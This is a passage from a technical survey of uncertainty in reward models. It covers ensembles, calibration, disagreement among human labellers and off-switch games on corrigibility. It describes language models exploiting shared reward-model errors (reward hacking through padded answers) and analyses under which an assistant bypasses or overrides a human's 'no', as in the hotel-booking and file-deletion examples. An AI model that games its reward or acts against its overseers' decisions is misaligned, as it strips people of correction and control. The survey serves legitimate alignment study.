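where $\beta$ sets the price. If changing the distribution is very expensive, the formula gives the mean. As the price approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If $p$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it gives $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$, so the common rules are all versions of one formula.

A Bayesian derivation with no adversary gives the same formula with both minus signs changed to plus signs, so uncertainty *raises* an answer's reward. The penalty therefore comes from assuming that the errors will be unfavourable, not from uncertainty alone. That assumption is reasonable when training searches for answers that the reward models overrate.

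In Hahami and colleagues' illustration, eight of ten members score a suspect answer highly and two score it low, so the formula lowers its reward. But no member scores the padded answer below 2.0, and the imagined adversary can't push a score below the lowest member's. At $\beta = 0.5$, the padded answer gets a higher reward than the good one, 2.07 compared with 1.35. The subtraction rule is also imprecise in small ensembles, because with five members the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

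### Newer ways to measure and use the uncertainty

Since an ensemble is only one way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, a better method might find errors that ensembles miss. *RewardUQ* compared four methods:

- 20 small networks on top of one fixed language model;
- eight copies of a language model, each with its own small set of trainable weights;
- one model run 20 times with random parts switched off;
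- a Bayesian posterior over the weights of a final linear layer.

The scoring rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the 20 small networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The two methods that leave the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been tuned as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

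Every method had an expected calibration error below 0.1 on the two models examined most closely. The comparison didn't test whether any method prevents reward hacking, but its results fit those of Eisenstein and colleagues, in that what ensemble members share seems to matter at least as much as how one measures their differences.

Methods that use disagreement to choose what to label have also improved since Gleave and Irving's attempt. In *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), a language model writes 20 answers to each request, and each member of an ensemble picks the answer it scores highest. The request goes to a labeller if the picks are spread over several answers, and the ensemble supplies the label if they mostly coincide. The table compares AERO with labelling every request and with SEA, an earlier method that also uses an ensemble to explore.

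| Language model | Labelling every request | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.9% (64,000 labels) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |

The percentages are win rates against a reference model, judged by another language model and adjusted for length. AERO matched or beat SEA with about a third fewer labels, although its lead on the two Llama models is too small to be meaningful. Sending the same share of requests to the labeller at random gave worse results at every budget, so disagreement did identify requests worth labelling.

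Two differences from Gleave and Irving's experiment may help explain the better result. First, AERO generates new answers throughout training, while Gleave and Irving chose from a fixed pool, which they acknowledged might understate the benefit. Second, AERO's labels came from a reward model that always gives the same verdict on the same pair. Human verdicts are noisier, and Singhal and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

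AERO would not send the padded answer to the labeller, because all five models agree in scoring it highest. If these were the only two candidates, AERO would discard the request, because the average prediction of 65% is too close to 50%. If the average were further from 50%, AERO would train the language model on the ensemble's own label, which favours the padded answer.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a similar case, in which a user asks for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives 8 to a concise answer and 20 to a long one full of bold type and buzzwords. The training method compares each score with its group's average of 9, so it discourages the concise answer and strongly reinforces the long one.

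Their remedy is to predict a range of ratings for each answer. They use held-out data to make the ranges wide enough to contain 90% of actual ratings, and they give answers with wide ranges less weight in training. To test the ranges, they looked at the half of the test answers whose ranges were narrowest. For these answers, the model explained 54%, 79% and 98.5% of the variation in ratings on three datasets, compared with 40%, 63% and 88% for a standard ensemble.

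These tests used existing answers, and Pan and colleagues leave broader tests during reinforcement learning to future work. They warn that the ranges may become unreliable if training moves the answers far from the held-out data, which is when reward hacking tends to appear. The ranges also describe how people rate answers, so if raters reliably gave padded answers high marks, the range for those answers would be narrow and high, and training would reinforce the padding.

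Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, spells out an assumption that such methods rely on. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the learned reward and the true one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta| \;\le\; f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h),$$

where $\sigma_m$ measures disagreement among a system's value estimates, $\sigma_h$ measures disagreement among human raters, and $f$ increases with both. Discounting rewards on this basis reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in experiments on small grid worlds and simulated robots, with simulated raters. For the padded answer, though, the error is large while the models barely disagree, and human raters might agree about it too. One can still satisfy the inequality by making $f$ large even at zero disagreement, but then agreement is no longer a sign that the reward is accurate.

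### The comparison with images

Ensembles have a better record in other fields. Gleave and Irving cite successes in a range of applications, including choosing which images to label. They also note that most earlier work trained networks from scratch, so shared pretraining, rather than anything about values, may partly explain the weaker results with reward models.

Ensembles of perceptual detectors and ensembles of reward models share their most basic failure. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. Five detectors trained only on dry roads could all mistake a reflection on wet tarmac for a pedestrian. Averaging would remove their independent errors but not this shared one, just as it doesn't remove a preference for padding that reward models share. More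 varied training helps in both cases.

Training a language model against a reward model can change its answers in ways that exploit the reward model's mistakes. This pressure is unusual in perception, since wet roads don't change in response to a detector's mistakes, but it isn't specific to values. A system trained to generate images that pedestrian detectors score highly would probably exploit the detectors' shared errors too.

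The clearer difference is in how engineers can discover and correct a shared error, and the changes that Eisenstein and colleagues observed vary in this respect. Lists are the easiest case. They were about equally common in the answers labellers preferred and the ones they rejected, so the labels showed no general preference for lists, and the reward models had probably extrapolated badly. Developers could treat this like the wet road, by having people compare some answers full of lists and adding the results to the training data.

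Long, copied summaries are harder to correct because the labellers slightly preferred summaries that were longer and copied more, and training greatly exaggerated this preference. It may have been genuine, or it may have come from haste, which is how Ziegler's team explained the copying in their earlier project. If it came from haste, the reward models correctly learned what labellers choose, which isn't what people want. More labels collected in the same way would reinforce the error, and a larger ensemble would reproduce it more precisely. An engineer can check the labels on photographs of wet roads against the roads themselves, but no record shows what a hurried labeller would have wanted with more time.

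The reward models may have judged the news summaries correctly. Their task was to check whether a summary was consistent with the article, and a summary without numbers can't get them wrong. Readers also want the numbers, but the reward didn't include that, and even perfect agreement among the models would not reveal the omission. Similarly, in perception, five detectors may correctly agree that there is no pedestrian while a fallen tree blocks the road. The tree will be discovered when the car reaches it, but a reader who never sees the missing figures may not know that anything is missing.

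People can correct a shared bias once they know about it. The benchmark behind AERO's win rates adjusts for length because language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers. Developers could similarly build one member of an ensemble to assume that labellers overrate length. Suppose this sixth model scores the padded answer 0.6 and the good one 1.7. The padded answer still has the higher mean (1.83 to 1.48) and the higher mean minus standard deviation (1.22 to 1.15), but the good answer now has the higher minimum (1.0 to 0.6).

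However, using the minimum means that one member's low score can rule out an answer, so the sixth model would do harm if users really did want the longer one. The ensemble's scores can't show whether users wanted it, because the scores depend on the assumptions about labellers built into each member. To find out, the developers would need evidence about why people chose the longer answers.

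## What human disagreement means and what calibration can be checked against

Developers check a reward model's probabilities against more human responses, as *RewardUQ* did, because nobody has a record of what people want. Unlike a detector's calibration score, which depends on what was actually at the roadside, a reward model's score depends on votes, and very different groups of people can produce the same votes.

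### One split, two populations

Suppose labellers compare a blunt and a gentle reply to a request like the novelist's, and 60% choose the blunt one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward between the two replies is

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41.$$

A model that predicts a 60% chance that a writer will prefer a blunt reply to a gentle one is perfectly calibrated if every writer picks the blunt reply on 60% of occasions. It is also perfectly calibrated if 60% of writers always want bluntness and 40% always want gentleness. An assistant should behave differently in these two cases. If every writer wavers, it loses little by being blunt with everybody. If there are two firm groups, being blunt with everybody gives 40% of writers the wrong reply every time, which the assistant would have prevented by asking each writer at the start which kind they wanted.

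Asking each labeller twice would show whether a 60/40 vote comes from people who all waver or from groups with firm views. Waverers would repeat their first answer 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while members of firm groups always would. The identity that splits an ensemble's variance into two parts also applies here, with people in place of networks. The vote's total variance of 0.24 lies entirely within each person if everyone wavers, and entirely between people if the groups are firm.

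Most preference data can't be used for this test. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that the major public datasets either have one labeller per comparison or merge several labellers' votes into a single label.

### How pooled votes treat strong preferences

Votes also don't measure how much people care. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 from getting reply A instead of reply B, and the other 40% lose 5. A wins 60% of comparisons, even though the average effect of choosing it is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4.

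*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic case. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback, including whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. That helps the majority slightly, but it may leave poorer students unaware of how they could afford college.

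The researchers call family income *hidden context* here, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. A labeller's identity, mood and reading of the instructions can all be hidden context. They proved that when it is present, standard training ranks answers by *Borda count*, the voting rule that philosophers also considered for combining moral theories. An answer's Borda count is its average share of the vote against the other answers. The reason lies in the condition that the learned scores $\hat u$ satisfy once training on randomly chosen pairs is complete (leaving aside a small penalty on large scores):

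$$\sum_b \sigma\bigl(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\bigr) = \sum_b p(a,b) \quad \text{for every answer } a,$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. The left side adds up the predicted vote shares of answer $a$ and the right side adds up the real ones. A higher score always means a higher sum on the left, so the answers with the highest average vote share get the highest scores.

Suppose 60% of labellers rank three replies, from best to worst, as blunt, gentle, vague, while the other 40% rank them as gentle, vague, blunt.

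| Reply | Share against blunt | Share against gentle | Share against vague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted reward model gives the gentle reply the highest reward, although most people prefer the blunt reply to it. Without the vague reply in the comparisons, the blunt reply would have received the highest reward. The model matches each reply's average vote share exactly, but it predicts that about 58% of people prefer the gentle reply to the blunt one, when only 40% do.

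A gentle reply may be a sensible compromise for these labellers. But the outcome depends on which other replies the developers happened to generate, and labellers have a reason to misreport their preferences, whereas a signpost has no stake in how a detector classifies it. If the 60% pretended to like the gentle reply least, its average would fall to 40% and the blunt reply would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a ranking learned from pooled comparisons matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because information about the grant matters enormously to some students and hardly at all to others. In general, no method can recover average benefits from pooled comparisons alone, because people's votes don't record how much an answer matters to them. Everyone would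 vote the same way even if the grant mattered ten times as much to the poorer students.

With the right model of a person's mistakes, her noisy choices can reveal how strongly she prefers something. But when many people vote and each has a firm preference, the split shows only how many are on each side. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving little weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, since letting the people with the most extreme preferences decide could be dangerous.

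### Learning a spread instead of a score

Their remedy is to train a reward model that outputs a distribution of rewards for each answer. In the simplest version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to a point. The spread represents differences between people or circumstances, so it needn't shrink as data accumulate.

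The researchers tested this on a dataset in which labellers had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model's input didn't include which criterion applied. The answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in reward when the researchers trained the model on the helpfulness comparisons, 77% on the harmlessness comparisons and 53% on both together. The drop showed that the combined data depended on something missing from the model's input.

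Another test used pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. A distributional model that scored each answer by the first percentile of its rewards did so in 13.4%, but was two percentage points less accurate about helpfulness. When the same model used the mean instead, the figure was 32.1%, so the improvement came from scoring answers by the low end of their reward distributions.

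However, comparisons alone don't determine the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They add two labels for each answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is at least good. Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the rewards at which an answer becomes acceptable and good, let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of ratings that reach each level, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

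$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

This example assumes that people's ratings of a reply are normally distributed, with thresholds of 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of people find a reply acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean rating is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If 60% find another reply acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is about 4. People asked to choose between the two would split evenly, so the vote wouldn't show that the second reply is far more divisive.

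The method outperformed its rivals on four datasets with divided preferences. But it assumes that "good" stands for the same amount of benefit for everyone. Designers need the same kind of shared unit before they can average rival accounts of what someone wants. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took the extra labels from other reward models or language models acting as judges. The results therefore give more evidence about prediction than about whether the learned spread matches real differences between people.

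### Whether the disagreement is noise

This would matter little if labellers disagreed mainly out of carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets that had kept individual votes, one with four labellers for each of 10,000 pairs of answers and the other with three to five for each of 12,000. Labellers preferred opposite answers in 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second, not counting disagreements in which nobody had more than a slight preference.

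The researchers then read samples of these disputes and classified their causes, allowing more than one per dispute. Differences over length were the most common cause, appearing in 38% and 44% of the two samples. Unclear requests played a part in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. These classifications are also judgements, and three of the researchers agreed on them only moderately well. Still, most of the disputes look like the one over blunt and gentle replies, where reasonable people want different things.

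Standard reward models didn't detect these disputes. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two answers' rewards identified pairs on which labellers had strong and opposite preferences. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. A model that learned a mean and a variance from all the votes scored 0.62 and 0.58 on the two datasets, so it still missed many disputes. It predicted which answer people would choose just as well as the standard models did.

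Language models that act as judges have the same fault. On the first dataset, a judge declared a winner in 74% of the pairs that labellers disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. This can penalise a model for asking the user to clarify, which assistance games recommend. In a sample from a popular benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found six unclear requests where one model had asked what the user meant, and the judge marked that model down in five.

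Adding more labellers doesn't always settle a dispute either. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019, *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*) showed each of 500 pairs of sentences to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair, they held back ten ratings and fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several to the rest. They then tested how well each predicted the ten. If people were making random errors around one right answer, the mixture shouldn't predict better than the single curve.

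Ratings for most pairs formed one main cluster, but 20% of pairs had a substantial second cluster. People divided, for example, over whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. In a follow-up, disagreement grew with more context. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for a whole paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this part exploratory because longer texts are also more tiring to judge.

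Looking at people's reasons also helps. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used a dataset in which three people had labelled each social media post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that decided their label. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, the labellers split only between hateful and offensive. Two people who labelled such a post differently had usually highlighted largely the same words, and sometimes exactly the same ones. This suggests that they understood the post the same way but drew the line between offence and hatred in different places. Muhumuza and colleagues caution that, with only three labellers per post, they can't rule out that one labeller misread it.

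Forcing people to choose one answer can also make them appear to disagree when they don't. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 people in Malaysia mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. Their example of a question with more than one acceptable answer is the year of the country's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Three people judged the answers to each prompt, and for 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers had majority approval.

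That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because participants accepted about 65% of all answers. Accepting answers at random at that rate would produce the same pattern for about 80% of prompts. The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence that they saw merit in more than one answer.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Some labellers may have no view to report, in which case they are neither disagreeing nor making mistakes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no stable opinion and had answered anyway. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. For example, people choose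 differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% death rate. They may also choose one option over another but rate the other higher.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for both non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. One labeller rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100, though it consisted only of a user writing "Hello" and the assistant offering to help. They see this as a non-attitude, because a greeting gives people hardly anything to have a preference about. Another labeller gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. They treat this as a constructed preference, because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

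Wording also affected harm ratings. When the researchers compared ratings for requests that meant the same thing, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

These inconsistencies affect the overall verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. (An appendix, which simulates panels of five labellers, lists 17 prompts whose verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted.) They also report a 13.2-point shift in mean ratings, but this is the gap between the more consistent half of the labellers, who rated the prompts as more harmful, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore move the overall mean by only about half as much.

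The removed ratings also may not have been noise. This part of the analysis compared how much a person's ratings varied within one theme of harm with how much they varied overall. It didn't use repeated questions, so someone who distinguishes carefully between mild and serious requests on the same theme could count as inconsistent. If such people also tend to be more lenient, removing them excludes a point of view.

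Supporters of standard methods can reply that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. They object when the person has no preference, or when their answer depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the options.

They also warn that consistent answers can mislead. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each would repeat their own answers if asked again, so repeating the question can't show whether two groups with consistent answers want different things or understood the instructions differently.

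### Disputed labels in perception

People disagree about images too. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared eight image-recognition models with human labellers on two datasets. One has 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 50 people. The other has 3,572 faces, with up to ten votes each on the expression. For 50.4% of the photographs and 33.5% of the faces, all eight models agreed but the people didn't. The correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. They conclude that nobody should rely on a model's uncertainty to find ambiguous images without checking it first.

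For the photographs, however, the models' confidence was usually justified. The models agreed on the label for 5,044 photographs that people disagreed about, and a majority of the models chose the wrong label for only 8 of them. With 50 labellers, one mistake is enough to count as disagreement, and a blurred photograph of a deer still shows a deer even if some people call it a horse. Matching people's uncertainty would have made a model less confident but no more accurate.

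The faces are different because their labels are majority votes, and the dataset doesn't record what the people in the pictures felt. A model that gets a face "right" has only agreed with most of the labellers, as a reward model does. So some perceptual tasks also lack an independent answer. But an engineer who doubts a deer label can look for a sharper photograph, and there is no equally neutral way to learn more about what the novelist wanted.

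Human disagreement is also hard to classify as either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. If a model is given only the request and the two replies, a 60/40 split in votes is aleatoric, because more votes of the same kind won't reduce the uncertainty. But the uncertainty disappears if the model is also given each user's past choices and the users fall into groups that choose consistently.

Using an ensemble can lead to the opposite mistake. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five copies of one language model judge social media posts from different standpoints, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The standard calculation counts all disagreement among the five as epistemic, as if better models would remove it, but the disagreement may come from the priorities the researchers assigned.

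Wawer and Chudziak compared the models' written reasons as well as their verdicts. They suspected a conflict of values when the reasons were similar but the verdicts differed. On 1,000 posts, a signal that used both correlated with disagreement among human raters at 0.41, compared with 0.34 for the verdicts alone. They claim only that this helps predict which posts people will disagree about, not that they have found the cause.

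Researchers also dispute the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for ordinary predictions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers discuss under these names. Young's proof that some epistemic uncertainty remains after any amount of the usual data also gives reason to question the division. The difficulty of classifying human disagreement is therefore not by itself a sign that values are special.

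### What a forecast of votes can settle

The best defence of calibration for value judgements is to treat a reward model as a forecast of how people will answer, which is a weaker claim than treating it as a measure of what they want. If the model predicts that 60% of a population will choose the blunter of two replies, developers can check this by asking a few hundred new people from that population and counting how many do.

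Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, can mislead when people disagree, as Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They used sentence pairs that earlier labellers had found hard to agree on, with 100 votes for each pair, and considered an ideal forecaster that knew the exact share of votes for every label. The measure compares a forecaster's confidence with how often its prediction matches the majority label. The ideal forecaster always picks that label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence equals the majority's share of the vote, which averaged about 75%. Its calibration error is therefore 0.25, which is worse than the 0.14 of a real language model.

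A standard correction reduced the real model's calibration error to 0.03 but hardly improved its forecasts of the vote. Baan and colleagues score each forecast by adding up the differences between the predicted and actual shares and dividing by two, so a forecast of 75/25 for a 60/40 vote scores 0.15. The correction reduced the model's average score only from 0.26 to 0.22, while the ideal forecaster scores zero. The problem comes from merging the votes into one label. If each vote counted as a separate label, the ideal forecaster would also pass the usual test.

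A model that scores well on this measure can help an assistant recognize which requests are likely to divide people. But Baan and colleagues assume that everyone who labels an item draws from the same distribution, so a perfect forecaster would predict the same 60/40 split whether each person wavers between the two labels or two groups firmly disagree.

The forecast also doesn't determine what to do. Suppose users have firm preferences about tone, and the assistant knows that exactly 60% want bluntness and the rest don't. Being blunt with everybody satisfies 60% of users. Asking each user satisfies all of them but interrupts them. Choosing a tone at random, with a 60% chance of being blunt, satisfies only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, which makes it the worst of the three policies for choosing a tone. Matching the spread of human answers may still be a good aim for other purposes, such as representing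 the range of opinion on a political question, and Xu and colleagues suggest it as one test of whether a model reflects human diversity.

Someone also has to decide whose answers the model should forecast. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, where the organisers must define the population before recruiting anyone. The college chatbot might forecast its current customers' votes perfectly and still serve poorer students badly. Even with the right population, we can't tell from a forecast that 40% will object whether those people would lose 1 or 5.

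## Whether uncertainty about values keeps a system open to correction

Developers who know that 40% of users will object, but not how much those users stand to lose, will sometimes give a machine the wrong goal. People then need to be able to stop it. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and other supporters of the hidden-quantity view hope that uncertainty removes this reason, and much of the interest in value uncertainty comes from that hope. If a machine is trying to give people what they want and isn't sure what that is, it can treat someone reaching for the off switch as evidence that its plan is bad.

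### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the idea in a model with a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's only aim is to maximise her utility.

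Suppose she knows $U$ and allows the action only when $U$ isn't negative. Waiting then yields $U$ when the action is good for her and 0 when it is bad, for an average of $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Acting at once yields $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average. Since $\max(U,0)$ is never smaller than $U$ and never smaller than 0,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

So the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains if it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. If it would otherwise have acted, the gain is the harm she prevents.

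This depends on a link between $U$ and her decision. If the switch went off at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options. But the robot's doubt needn't be about her values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot might know her utility function exactly and still lack a fact that she has. An assistant might be certain that a novelist wants to be published, but it should still wait before sending off her manuscript if she may know that the publisher is about to close.

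People also make mistakes. Suppose that sending the manuscript is worth 10 to the novelist with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise, and that she gives the wrong answer at rate $e$, whichever answer is right. Waiting is then worth

$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p-e),$$

and acting at once is worth $10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p-1)$. If $p$ is at least a half, waiting is better only while $e$ is below $1-p$.

| Chance that she wants it sent | Acting at once | Waiting, if she never errs | Waiting, if she errs 5% of the time | Waiting is best while her error rate is below |
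|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

An assistant that is 60% sure it is right will wait even for someone quite careless. One that is 99% sure will wait only for someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time, and even then it gains so little that a slight inconvenience from asking would cancel the benefit. This is true whether or not the 99% is justified.

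Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a milder model of error, in which she errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the chance that she allows the action, $\pi'$ is how steeply that chance rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, $\sigma^2$. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. As the robot learns, $\sigma^2$ shrinks and the second term comes to outweigh the first. Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

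Designers can't solve the problem by exaggerating the robot's uncertainty. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty strengthened its reason to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

A robot with no uncertainty is even less likely to defer. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 robots that learned a person's utilities from 30 noisy choices. The robots that kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. When the person can err, a robot needs some uncertainty to defer, but the table shows that uncertainty alone isn't enough.

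### Listening without obeying

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) examines a case adapted from Russell, in which an assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so he is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer misleads him more than about 1.2% of the time, he does better to book without asking.

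The novelist's assistant, with the same 90% confidence, would tolerate an error rate of 10%. Rob tolerates less because he has little to lose. Let $G$ be the average gain that the good cases contribute and $L$ the average loss that the bad cases contribute. Waiting is best while the error rate is below $L/(G+L)$, which is 1/(9+1), or 10%, for the manuscript and 0.5/(40.5+0.5), or about 1.2%, for the hotel. A machine that expects large benefits and small risks from its plan therefore has very little reason to wait, and a machine with mistaken values may judge its plan this way.

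Neth also separates deferring from learning. Good's theorem about free evidence implies that, on average, Rob can't lose by hearing Alice's answer before he chooses. But deferring means doing what she says, so he can't book after a "no". Suppose her answers are wrong 2% of the time. After a "no", the chance that she would like the hotel falls from 90% to about 16%. The booking is worth 45 to her on average if she would like it and −5 if she wouldn't, so its expected value is still about 2.8. Rob would therefore be willing to hear her answer, but he would book the hotel even if she said "no".

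Whether this is sensible depends on Rob's prior. Designers turned to value uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and Neth argues that the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down. The prior also matters in the block-building game. If the robot models the human as working alone and starts from some priors, she can't stop it from building the wrong shape, so Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term.

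Some researchers don't regard disobedience as a fault. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli and colleagues showed in 2017 that when people make mistakes, a machine with a good model of their preferences can serve them better by acting on those preferences than by following every instruction. The toddler's car is an example. The result doesn't apply when the model is bad, and people outside the machine may not be able to tell whether it is.

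### What the human can't see

In the original game, the human knows whether the action is good. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when the machine has information that she lacks. In their main example, an assistant has some code that would delete files from a woman's computer. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which kind of code it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

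| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the assistant does better by bypassing her half of the time, even though she makes no mistakes and they both want the same thing.

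The assistant is certain of the human's values here, since both players know the whole table. Whether it should defer depends on who knows more about the facts. Garber and colleagues proved that a machine can always defer without loss if the human has all the relevant information it has, and that it never needs to defer if it has all the relevant information she has. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting her see the full version number instead of its first digit raises the best average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant goes from waiting every time to waiting for only one of the two kinds of code.

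The assistant could also defer every time without loss if it could tell her everything it had observed. That is easy when the message is "legacy" or "modern", but not when a system has read more documents than she could read in a year. *Human Control* (2023) proves a guarantee about shutdown in assistance games that instead requires the machine to know what the human has observed. It also requires that the human never request a shutdown that isn't needed.

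### A fault in the machine's own model

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers what happens if the programmers make a mistake ("CIRL" is the original name for assistance games). In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers wrote a plus sign instead of a minus, which would make the machine mistake the −50 for 54.

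A machine with this fault is still uncertain what the human wants, and it gives the right odds to the two possibilities. But it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing she says makes any difference. In 5% of cases this leads to a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. She gains at most 2 in the other cases, so the average is negative whatever she does. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because stopping isn't the best option under either possibility in the faulty machine's calculations.

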